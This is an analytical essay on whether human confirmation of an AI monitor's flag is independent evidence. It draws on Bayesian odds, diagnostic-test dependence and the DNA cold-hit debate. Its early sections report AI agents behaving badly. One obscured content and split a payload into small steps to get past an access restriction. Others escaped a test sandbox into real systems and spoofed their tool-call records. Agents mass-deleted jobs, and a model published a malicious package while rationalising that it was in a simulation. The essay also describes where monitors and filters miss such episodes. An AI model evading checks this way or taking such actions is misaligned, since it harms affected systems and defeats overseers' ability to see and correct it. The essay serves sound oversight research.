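# Is human confirmation of a flagged AI episode independent evidence?

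## What happens between an automated flag and a human verdict?

Offline monitoring means checking what an AI system did after it has done it. The companies that build the most capable language models also use them as agents, which are given a task and then run commands, edit files and call other software with little human help. These agents write code and carry out safety research inside the companies, and one that worked around its instructions could do real damage. They also produce far more work than people can read. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the usual solution. Separate AI models read the records of the agents' work and pick out suspicious activity, then people examine that activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

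An episode is one run of a model on a task or conversation, from start to finish. Its transcript records the messages, the tool calls (commands the model sends to other software), the results and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The monitor is the automated system that scores transcripts, a flag is its signal that someone should look at an episode, and the reviewer is the person who looks. A confirmation is the reviewer's verdict that the episode was bad, or other evidence to that effect gathered after the flag. A confirmed episode therefore comes with two judgments, the monitor's and the person's. The second is sometimes a separate piece of evidence and sometimes mostly a repeat of the first, and telling which requires knowing what happened between them.

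### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) recounts one case in which an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried one way after another to get past the restriction. It obscured suspicious content and split the construction of a payload into steps small enough that none looked obviously wrong by itself. Eventually it switched to an approach that followed the rules.

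When an episode ends, OpenAI's monitor, which is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Within 30 minutes it assigns the episode a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. In the access-denied case, the wording of OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. The company rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

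Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of episodes, more than 99.9% of the traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff tried to provoke bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of episodes were escalated for review.

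The 1,000 is a count of alerts, not of bad episodes. Tarre doesn't say how many the two teams upheld. An alert caused by the company's own testers is a success for the monitor, but it isn't a case of an agent going wrong in ordinary work.

### Where episodes drop out on the way

A reviewer can judge only what the transcript contains, and transcripts can be incomplete or inaccurate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood, investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The agents had also learned to spoof their tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs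 no longer matched what they had done. A monitor and a reviewer who both rely on such a record will be misled in the same way.

A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a case with no monitoring record, drawing on Anthropic's own document. Agents running outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this.

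Even when a transcript exists, the monitor may receive only part of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors for the company's internal traffic. The first receives only the agent's output, and it covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups. The second also receives the prompts, but it samples only a quarter of the exchanges in which those agents take an action and 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use. Because most transcripts contain many actions, the one-in-four sample still reaches most prompts from the common set-ups.

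A filter then discards most of the flags. For the second monitor, it removes 95% of them, mostly familiar kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool brings the most worrying of the rest to researchers. The researchers read about 50 episodes a week across both monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts Anthropic's flags at roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, so researchers read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Some proposals for overseeing untrusted models also assume that human audits are limited, and reserve them for the most suspicious actions.

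The filter also makes mistakes. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them made it through. Two real incidents, in which a model inadvertently deleted cluster jobs en masse, were flagged but never reached the researchers, probably because the filter prioritizes high-risk kinds of misconduct. The 50 episodes the reviewers saw had therefore been selected twice, mostly by AI models.

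Searches of old transcripts work the same way. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. A later search found a fourth, and in September the company expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a similar use of AI tools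 to search transcripts for signs that a model cheated on a test.

### What the reviewer has to go on

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published process includes a blind review, in which the reviewer would open a transcript without knowing whether or why the monitor had flagged it. OpenAI's teams respond to alerts after the monitor has assigned each episode a category and severity. Anthropic's researchers start from a model-written summary that directs them to the most concerning actions. This is a sensible use of limited reviewer time, since an agent's transcript can be very long. But reviewers know before they start reading that something in the transcript looked bad, and they usually know what it was.

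Outside customers get less information about a flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guidance for developers who build on its models, says that an alert may include a reason, but only as a category description. The reason can also be missing, for instance when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, and the developer then has to find the grounds for the flag alone. According to the guidance, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, but it "does not establish" that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against instructions. When the system stops a conversation, OpenAI wants someone to compare what the agent did with the work it was supposed to do.

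Reviewers do overrule monitors, so confirmation isn't automatic. One example follows a lapse at Anthropic, which let outside contractors chat with its models for almost a year while the filters against biological weapons were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later used a Claude model to check every human turn from that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harmful use.

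Human reviewers also sometimes dismiss correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened with flags on training environments, the tasks on which a model learns, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have as a result. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers should then dismiss fewer correct flags, but they will probably also confirm more incorrect ones.

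### Evidence from outside the transcript

Reviewers can base a verdict on more than reading the episode. The most thorough published follow-up concerns one of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The prompt told a model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public package repository for the Python programming language, and fifteen real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation. In July, Anthropic's staff largely took that at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

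By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Since July, it had restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence, asked it follow-up questions and examined its internal activations. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now judges that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. It concedes that its July account went too far in treating the model's statements as proof of what the model believed.

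The company also tested whether its offline monitor would have caught the episode. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about half when it could not. The same reasoning had misled the first human readers about the model's motive, though they had noticed the incident itself. Their error was also too lenient, whereas a false confirmation is too harsh. Still, this is a documented case of people and a monitor relying on the same bad evidence, so their agreement would have been very weak confirmation.

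### What a flag on a rare event is worth

Because serious misconduct is rare, even a monitor that catches most of it can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a company's agents run a million episodes and 100 of them are bad. The base rate, the share of all episodes that are bad, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad episodes and 1% of the harmless ones. (In April, Anthropic gave overall flag rates of 1.2% and 1% for its two monitors on internal traffic.) The monitor's recall, the share of bad episodes that it flags, is 90%. But there are 999,900 harmless episodes, so it also produces 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that are bad, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

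Odds make the same sum easier to carry forward. The odds that an episode is bad are the number of bad episodes set against the number of harmless ones, which before the flag is 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A flag turns up on 90% of bad episodes and 1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

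new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

That gives odds of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The flag has multiplied the odds of misconduct by 90, but the episode is still almost certainly harmless.

Now add a filter that removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps four bad episodes in five, figures loosely modelled on Anthropic's.

| | Bad episodes | Harmless episodes | Odds that an episode is bad |
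| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All episodes | 100 | 999,900 | 1 to 9,999 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 1 to 111 |
| Left after the filter | 72 | 500 | 1 to 7 |

Roughly one in eight episodes that reach the reviewer is bad, so a confirmed episode is more likely bad than harmless only if the confirmation has a likelihood ratio above 7. If a reviewer confirms nine in ten of the bad episodes, their false confirmation rate, the share of harmless flagged episodes they wrongly confirm as bad, has to stay below about 13%. Without the filter, it would have to stay below 0.8%, which would be hard for someone reading long transcripts that a monitor has already marked as suspicious.

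Companies could measure how often reviewers confirm correct flags and how often they confirm false ones. GovAI knew of no companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about their offline monitoring. It asks for the share of artificial attack transcripts reaching human review that reviewers escalate, which measures the first rate, but its five recommendations don't include the false confirmation rate. How much a confirmation proves depends on that second rate, because a reviewer who agreed with every flag would score perfectly on the first and add no information.

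Some episodes have something like a second witness. OpenAI's employees can report an agent's behaviour through internal channels, and the company says its monitor flagged every interaction they separately reported. GovAI fairly objects that this reveals little about the monitor if employees notice only the obvious cases. Still, an employee who reports an episode without having heard of any flag has found it without the monitor's help. A reviewer sees the episode because it was flagged, works from the same transcript as the monitor, and often starts with the monitor's label or summary. How much the reviewer's verdict adds to the flag depends on conditional independence, that is, on whether the flag still helps to predict the verdict once we know whether the episode was bad or harmless.

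## What would make a confirmation independent of the flag?

Write H for the claim that an episode was bad, F for the flag and C for the confirmation. P(C given H and F) is then the probability that a reviewer confirms an episode that is both bad and flagged. The flag and the confirmation are conditionally independent if two equations hold, one for bad episodes and one for harmless ones:

P(C given H and F) = P(C given H)

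P(C given not-H and F) = P(C given not-H)

A confirmation is independent of the flag if reviewers confirm bad episodes equally often whether or not the monitor flagged them, and are equally likely to wrongly confirm harmless episodes either way. Philosophers of science use much the same test to decide when different kinds of evidence count separately. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, add that each piece of evidence must also support the claim by itself. They prove that two pieces of evidence that pass the independence test and meet this added requirement always support the claim more strongly together than either does alone.

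The equations treat bad and harmless episodes separately because flags and verdicts should be correlated across all episodes, since a good monitor and a good reviewer both respond to whether the episode was bad. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with unrelated errors, each right 90% of the time, will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right that often. On yes-or-no questions they will also both be wrong 1% of the time, so 82% agreement is no sign that one judge is following the other. To measure agreement beyond the expected level, researchers subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest possible excess. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, the result would be (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5.

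Statisticians who study medical and veterinary tests make the same comparison within one group at a time. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* takes healthy animals, calculates how often two tests should both come back negative given their known accuracy, and compares that with how often they actually do. Any surplus is dependence between the tests that the animals' health doesn't explain. For AI episodes, the surplus matters most among harmless ones, where it shows up as false alarms that reviewers then confirm.

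### A confirmed flag, worked through

The probability that a bad episode gets both a flag and a confirmation is P(F given H) × P(C given H and F). Dividing this by the same product for harmless episodes gives the likelihood ratio of the two pieces of evidence together:

combined ratio = [P(F given H) / P(F given not-H)] × [P(C given H and F) / P(C given not-H and F)]

The left-hand fraction is the flag's likelihood ratio, and the right-hand fraction is what the confirmation adds once the flag is known. The formula holds whether or not the flag and the confirmation are independent. Conditional independence lets us replace the right-hand fraction with the reviewer's general record, P(C given H) / P(C given not-H). Balding (2016), in *Evaluating DNA evidence*, gives a courtroom example in which that replacement goes wrong. Two friends witness a crime together and discuss it afterwards. Each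 statement looks like strong evidence by itself, but after hearing one, a juror learns very little from the other, whose likelihood ratio is now close to one.

The monitor in the earlier example flags 90% of bad episodes and 1% of harmless ones, and 1 episode in 10,000 is bad, so the odds that a flagged episode is bad are about 1 to 111. If a reviewer confirms 95% of bad episodes and 5% of harmless ones, whether or not they were flagged, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 95 / 5, or 19. It raises the odds to 19 to 111, which is a probability of about 14.6%. Roughly six in seven confirmed flags are therefore wrong, even though the reviewer is fairly accurate and the confirmation is conditionally independent of the flag.

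In a variant of this example, the only change is that the reviewer wrongly confirms 50% of the harmless episodes that the monitor flagged. The reviewer still confirms 95% of bad episodes.

| Average results from a million episodes | 5% of flagged harmless episodes wrongly confirmed | 50% of flagged harmless episodes wrongly confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad episodes with a confirmed flag | 85.5 | 85.5 |
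| Harmless episodes with a confirmed flag | 500 | 5,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of the confirmation | 19 | 1.9 |
| Probability that a confirmed episode is bad | 14.6% | 1.7% |

The flag alone already made the probability 0.9%, so this second reviewer has not quite doubled it.

A company could easily miss the difference. Only 1% of harmless episodes are flagged, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms half of those and 4.5% of the rest still has an error rate of 5% across all harmless episodes. If the company tested its reviewers on ordinary transcripts, it would measure 5%, use a ratio of 19 in the formula and overstate the probability of misconduct more than eightfold.

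A fairly weak correlation is enough to do this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits the rate at which two judges accept the same false claim into the product of their error rates and a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. For judges with error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can reach 5% if they overlap completely. The monitor and reviewer above have error rates of 1% and 5% on harmless episodes, so their joint rate would be 0.05% if their errors were independent. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 50% of the monitor's false flags, the joint rate is 0.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. Gorbett and colleagues used internal activations to read 15 open-weight models' verdicts on true-or-false claims, and found an average error correlation of 0.36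 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These figures suggest that 0.21 isn't an extreme value, although they come from pairs of models judging short claims and don't estimate how a human review team would do.

### Selection by itself does no harm

As long as the two equations hold, letting the monitor choose what the reviewer reads doesn't change the odds that a flagged and confirmed episode is bad. Suppose the reviewer read all million episodes before anyone looked at the flags. The reviewer would confirm 95 of the 100 bad episodes and about 50,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. On average, the monitor would also have flagged 85.5 of those bad episodes and 500 of those harmless ones. Bad episodes would therefore make up 14.6% of those both flagged and confirmed, the same share as when the monitor flags first and the reviewer reads almost 990,000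 fewer transcripts.

Balding points out that the order in which a juror considers any two items of evidence can't change the result. In *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, Donnelly and Friedman (1999) likewise hold that searching a database doesn't weaken a DNA match, though they allow that knowing about the match may taint evidence investigators develop later.

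The argument requires flagged harmless episodes to be no harder to recognise as harmless than unflagged ones. There are several reasons why they would be harder in practice.

### Harmless episodes that look bad

A monitor's false alarms are harmless episodes that resemble misconduct, and whatever makes them resemble misconduct to a model is likely to have some effect on a human reviewer too. For example, an agent that keeps trying different ways to get past a locked door may be going against its instructions, or its owner may have asked it to test the lock.

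A small model shows how much this matters, even if the reviewer knows nothing about the flags. Suppose 2% of harmless episodes look like misconduct.

| | Share of harmless episodes | Monitor flags | Reviewer wrongly confirms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look like misconduct | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Look ordinary | 98% | 0.2% | 4% |
| All harmless episodes | 100% | about 1% | about 5% |

Within each kind of episode, the monitor and the reviewer make errors independently. But four in five of the monitor's false alarms look like misconduct, so the reviewer wrongly confirms about 49% of them, compared with 5% of all harmless episodes. This nearly matches the bad case in the worked example, even though neither the monitor nor the reviewer influenced the other.

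Independence is hard to establish because "harmless" covers many different situations. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach makes an argument of this kind, which Stegenga and Menon find compelling. He argues that even if a hypothesis is false, some rival hypothesis may explain both pieces of evidence, and then seeing one makes the other more likely. For example, if an agent was only testing a lock, that fact explains both the flag and the confirmation.

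Repeat medical tests produce very similar figures. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analyse data from Oxford on patients with symptoms who twice took a stool test for traces of blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. Of these, 63 (49%) tested positive again, compared with 48 (4%) of the 1,170 who had first tested negative. Presumably some of these patients had a harmless source of bleeding that set off both tests. In these data, a positive second test has a likelihood ratio of about 9 if one ignores the first test, but about 1.8 if one takes it into account. Only ten patients had cancer, so the ratios are rough, but accounting for the first test removes most of the second test's apparent value. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the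 Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) states the general rule that if two tests tend to raise false alarms about the same healthy animals, using them in series removes fewer false alarms than their separate accuracies suggest.

The differences between a person and a language model don't guarantee that their agreement counts for more. Many philosophers have assumed that evidence is independent if it comes from different instruments and rests on different theories, but Stegenga and Menon give a counterexample. They imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood; for the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone therefore points to La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have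 both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues point away from La Jolla, even though examining hair and typing blood are unrelated methods.

Stegenga and Menon admit that their example is contrived, but it is easy to imagine an agent that fits it. Mass deletion of files and the use of administrator rights are each suspicious alone, but together they may be typical of a routine clean-up job.

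### Both judges read the same record

In the cases so far, a more careful reader could have told a correct flag from a mistaken one, but sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information for any reader to do so. Suppose an agent deletes a folder because its user arranged this with the folder's owner over the phone. If the transcript doesn't mention the call, the monitor will flag the deletion, the reviewer will confirm it, and a second and third reviewer will probably do the same.

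This limits what any amount of reading can achieve. If one in ten of the monitor's false alarms has a transcript that would mislead everyone, even a reviewer who made no other mistakes would wrongly confirm 10% of the flagged harmless episodes, so the confirmation's likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 10. With the worked example's base rate and monitor, the probability that a confirmed episode was bad would be at most about 8%. Hiding the flag from the reviewer wouldn't raise this limit, because the transcript would still lack the phone call.

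Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, work through a case with the same structure. You think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Your friend Alex, who has heard a forecast, says there will be one, which raises your estimate to 68%. Then Jessie says so too. If Jessie heard a different forecast, your estimate should rise to 82%, but if both heard the same one, it should rise only to 76%. The second report is still evidence because friends can misreport a forecast, and two matching reports make it more likely that the forecast did predict a storm. But the forecasts in this example are right 80% of the time, so no number of friends repeating a single forecast could raise your estimate above 80%. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the transcript can catch the monitor's misreadings but not errors in the transcript itself.

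A shared source therefore matters less the more people can trust it. Stegenga and Menon don't count a shared assumption as a problem if it is extremely well established. That exception would cover a transcript that accurately records everything relevant, but not one with missing actions or spoofed commands, such as METR and Redwood found after the Hugging Face break-in.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which they saw under both electron and light microscopes. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact. According to Stegenga and Menon, the observations had all relied on the same technique for preparing the samples. A conclusion can still be true when its evidence shares a weakness. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that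 all six depended on the same purification method, which might have left some protein in the sample, and that this protein could be causing the transformation. The critics were right that the six results weren't independent, but DNA did cause the transformation.

Diagnostic tests show the problem especially clearly, because the part they share can often be identified. *The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* reports on a programme in eastern Congo where two positive rapid tests had a false positive rate of 10.5% against a more thorough laboratory test. (Some of these people may have been in early infection.) In half of the false positive cases, the laboratory test detected a reaction to a single protein, gp41, which several brands of rapid test target. A person whose blood reacts to that protein for a reason other than HIV can get a false positive on both rapid tests.

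A test with a different target can expose an error that repeating the first test would miss. In *Serial follow-up of repeat voluntary blood donors reactive for anti-HCV ELISA*, some donors repeatedly tested positive for hepatitis C on one test kit but negative on another, and further tests found no infection. Using the first kit again would only have produced more positives. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns against repeating a screening test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, and recommends a different kind of test after a positive result.

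Pilditch and colleagues recount a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that can favor repeating the same test when nobody knows how good it is. Repeated positives from one instrument make it more likely that the instrument isn't just producing noise, and that can be worth more than a positive from a second instrument. François Claveau went further and described cases in which making sources gradually more independent lowers the support they give. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a better measure of independence. I expect the exception to matter little for AI monitoring, since a company can find out how reliable its monitor is by testing it on episodes whose nature it already knows.

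Judges can also share habits of judgment, which matters when a second AI model checks the first one's flags or writes the summary a human reviewer starts from. On one set of benchmarks in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing models from different families cut the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

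### Reviewers who take the flag's word for it

A reviewer who would have dismissed a transcript may confirm it after learning that the monitor rated it as severe. This influence raises the false confirmation rate only for flagged episodes. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly earlier verdicts sway later judges.

A flag is real evidence, so even a careful reviewer who knows about it will give it some weight. The verdict then already reflects the flag, and multiplying the flag's likelihood ratio by the verdict's counts the flag twice. The company can avoid this by letting the reviewer weigh everything and treating the verdict as the final estimate, or by hiding the flag from the reviewer and combining it with the verdict afterwards.

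Agreement on unusual details can be very persuasive if the reviewer doesn't already know the monitor's reasons. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Liars would be unlikely to invent the same oddity separately, so each account strengthens the other. Similarly, if a reviewer who had seen no label picked out the same obscure command as the monitor and gave the same explanation of what was wrong with it, that would be much stronger evidence than a matching "yes". It would count for almost nothing if the reviewer had just read the monitor's summary.

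Blind review removes the influence of knowing that an episode was flagged. Other sources of dependence remain, because misleading transcripts and innocent episodes that look guilty still fool blind reviewers.

### Searching harder for one answer

Blind review does not help if the flag has affected which evidence the reviewer sees. After a flag, staff may search logs, messages and earlier runs for something that would explain it. Suppose they look in ten places, and each has a 5% chance of containing something that seems incriminating even when the episode is harmless. If the places are unrelated, the chance of finding at least one such item in a harmless episode is about 40%. Nobody searches unflagged episodes this way, so harmless episodes with a flag end up with more evidence against them than harmless episodes without one.

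A flag can influence the verdict even when the reviewer doesn't know about it. The colleagues who put the file together did know, and they may have stopped looking once they found something suspicious, or left out evidence that pointed the other way.

### Reviewers who stop believing the flags

Dependence can also be negative. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this as the second test catching a smaller share of true cases among people who tested positive on the first. A reviewer who sees 111 false alarms for every bad episode might well start to dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's reviewers, for whatever reason, did dismiss correct flags on training environments.

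When reviewers confirm fewer flags, the effect on the strength of each confirmation depends on how they decide which flags to dismiss. Suppose they dismiss a random 60% of flags unread and judge the rest as carefully as before. They now confirm 38% of flagged bad episodes and 2% of flagged harmless ones. The ratio of these rates is still 19, and a confirmed episode still has a 14.6% probability of being bad. If they instead read everything but confirm only blatant cases, they might confirm 60% of the bad episodes and 1% of the harmless ones. The ratio then rises to 60 and the probability to about 35%, so a confirmation from a sceptical reviewer can be stronger evidence than one from a neutral reviewer.

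When reviewers dismiss flags unread, however, a dismissal is weaker evidence that the episode was fine. In the worked example, about one in 2,100 flags dismissed by careful reviewers is a bad episode. If reviewers dismiss six in ten flags unread, the rate rises to about one in 180, hardly better than the one in 112 among unreviewed flags. These reviewers also confirm only 34 of the 90 bad episodes the monitor flagged.

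### Why flags and verdicts can't settle the matter

The probability that a confirmed flag marks a bad episode depends on five numbers: the base rate of bad episodes, the rates at which the monitor flags bad and harmless episodes, and the rates at which reviewers confirm each kind once flagged. A company that reviews only flagged episodes observes only the share of episodes that the monitor flags and the share of flags that reviewers uphold. Very different combinations of the five numbers can produce the same two shares. In the worked example, the independent reviewer upholds about 585 of 10,089 flags. A reviewer who upheld flags at random at the same rate would also confirm about 585, but only 0.9% of those episodes would be bad.

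Medical statisticians face a similar problem when no perfect test exists. Classical methods that allow for dependence between tests require results from at least four different tests, according to *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001). With fewer, researchers need outside assumptions. The simplest is that the tests are independent, but *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers this reasonable only if the tests have different biological bases, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other for genetic material.

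Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a judge that rarely contradicts itself can still make many such mistakes. To measure how often reviewers confirm false alarms, a company needs flagged episodes for which it has established by some other means whether the flag was correct.

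People outside the company have even less information. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie and says only that a storm is coming. Danny would say the same thing whether the other two heard one forecast or two, so the listener can't tell how much weight to give his words without knowing where Alex and Jessie got their information. Readers of an announcement that human reviewers confirmed an incident are in the same position, unless the company also explains what the reviewers knew and what they looked at.

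## Does finding a case by searching many weaken the evidence?

Announcements of AI incidents often say how many episodes the company searched. A large number can make a single finding less convincing, because something suspicious was bound to turn up somewhere. Forensic scientists have argued over a similar worry since the early 1990s. Police sometimes have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, so they search for a match in a database of DNA profiles from known people. A match found this way is called a cold hit, and the dispute is over whether it is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected.

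Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, explains the worry with a card trick. A magician puts a card face down, asks you to name any card, and then turns over the one you named, the ten of diamonds. The audience is impressed because the chance of this was 1 in 52. They wouldn't be impressed if the magician searched the pack for the ten of diamonds and held it up. A cold hit, which is a DNA match found by searching a database, seems more like the second performance. The FBI's national database held about 20 million profiles by April 2021, and dividing the strength of a match by that number would destroy most of its value.

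The match probability, p, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random has the same profile as the crime sample. The true source is practically certain to match, so the likelihood ratio of an ordinary match, R, is 1/p. If one person in a million has the profile, R is a million.

### The case for a discount

In a 1992 report, the US National Research Council complained that an investigator who searches a DNA database "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses" (quoted by Donnelly and Friedman). If 1 person in 10,000 has a certain DNA profile, a search of 1,000 unrelated people has about a 10% chance of finding it by coincidence. The council therefore wanted police to use a cold hit only as a lead. The laboratory would then compare the suspect with the crime sample on fresh markers (places in the genome that it hadn't used in the search), and the jury would hear only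 the match statistic for those markers.

Donnelly and Friedman show how much evidence this discards. Suppose 1 person in 10 million would share the match found by the search, and 1 in a million would share the match on the fresh markers. If the markers are independent, only 1 person in 10 trillion would match on both, but the jury hears only the 1 in a million figure from the fresh markers.

In 1996 the council instead advised using all the markers but multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles in the database. A match probability of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 1,000 after a search of 1,000 profiles. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the new report, points out that a search needs many markers to avoid producing several suspects. Using that many in the search can leave too few for the second test, and the crime sample may be too small to test again.

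The chapter defends this with an analogy to coin tosses. If you toss 20 coins once each and all land heads, which has a chance of about one in a million with fair coins, you have good reason to think they are biased. But if you repeat the experiment enough times, even fair coins will all land heads. The council thought searching a database was like repeating the experiment.

It also gave a second argument, which the statistician Anders Stockmarr developed in 1999. According to Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, Stockmarr objected that the data suggested the hypothesis "this person is the source", because nobody had reason to single the person out before the search. Investigators can state the hypothesis "someone in the database is the source" in advance. Once exactly one person has matched, the two hypotheses are equivalent. The likelihood ratio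 for the second is R divided by the number of people searched.

### Why a search might strengthen a match

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, replied that a court is trying the defendant, not the whole database. The evidence against him is that his profile matches and certain other people's profiles don't. The chance that the search would match anyone at all isn't part of that evidence.

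They compare two cases. In one, a shaky eyewitness identifies a man, and a DNA test then shows that he matches the crime scene sample. In the other, a DNA database search identifies him first, and the police then find the same eyewitness. As long as knowing about the match didn't influence the witness, the jury hears the same two facts in both cases. It's hard to see why the DNA match should count for less in the second case.

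In fact, Balding and Donnelly argue, it should count for slightly more, because the search has cleared other people. Donnelly and Friedman put this into a formula for a search that finds exactly one match:

likelihood ratio = R × (1 + mD/N)

- R is the likelihood ratio of an ordinary match, or 1/p.
- D is the number of people in the database who didn't match.
- N is the number of people who could have left the sample but aren't in the database.
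- m is how many times more likely each person in the database seemed, before the search, to be the source than each person outside it. If there is no reason to treat them differently, m is 1.

The formula comes from comparing the probability of the search result under each hypothesis. If the man who matched is the source, the result requires only that none of the D others match by chance. If he isn't, the source must be someone outside the database, because a source among the D others would have matched, and the man must have matched by coincidence, which has probability p. Before the search, the suspicion that fell on everyone else was split into mD parts for the D people now cleared and N parts for the people outside the database. Only the N parts remain, so the probability of the innocent explanation is multiplied by N/(mD + N). Dividing by that factor gives the formula.

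It gives sensible results at both extremes. If the police test only one man, D is zero and the ratio is R. If the database contains everyone who could have left the sample, N is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the man must be the source, assuming the laboratory made no mistake.

The council's correction fails at the second extreme, a search of everybody on earth. Such a search is certain to find a match, so dividing by the size of the database would make the match almost worthless as evidence, even though it identifies the culprit beyond doubt. The council acknowledged that searching the whole population should give a definitive answer, but Donnelly and Friedman complain that it never explained how to reconcile this with its rule.

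Balding and Donnelly found that the correction had other odd results. A defence lawyer could ask the police to search more databases and, if no one else matched, claim that the case against the client had become weaker. In ordinary investigations, detectives often test one suspect after another until somebody matches. If they were determined to keep going until they found a match, they would eventually get one, and by the council's logic it would prove nothing.

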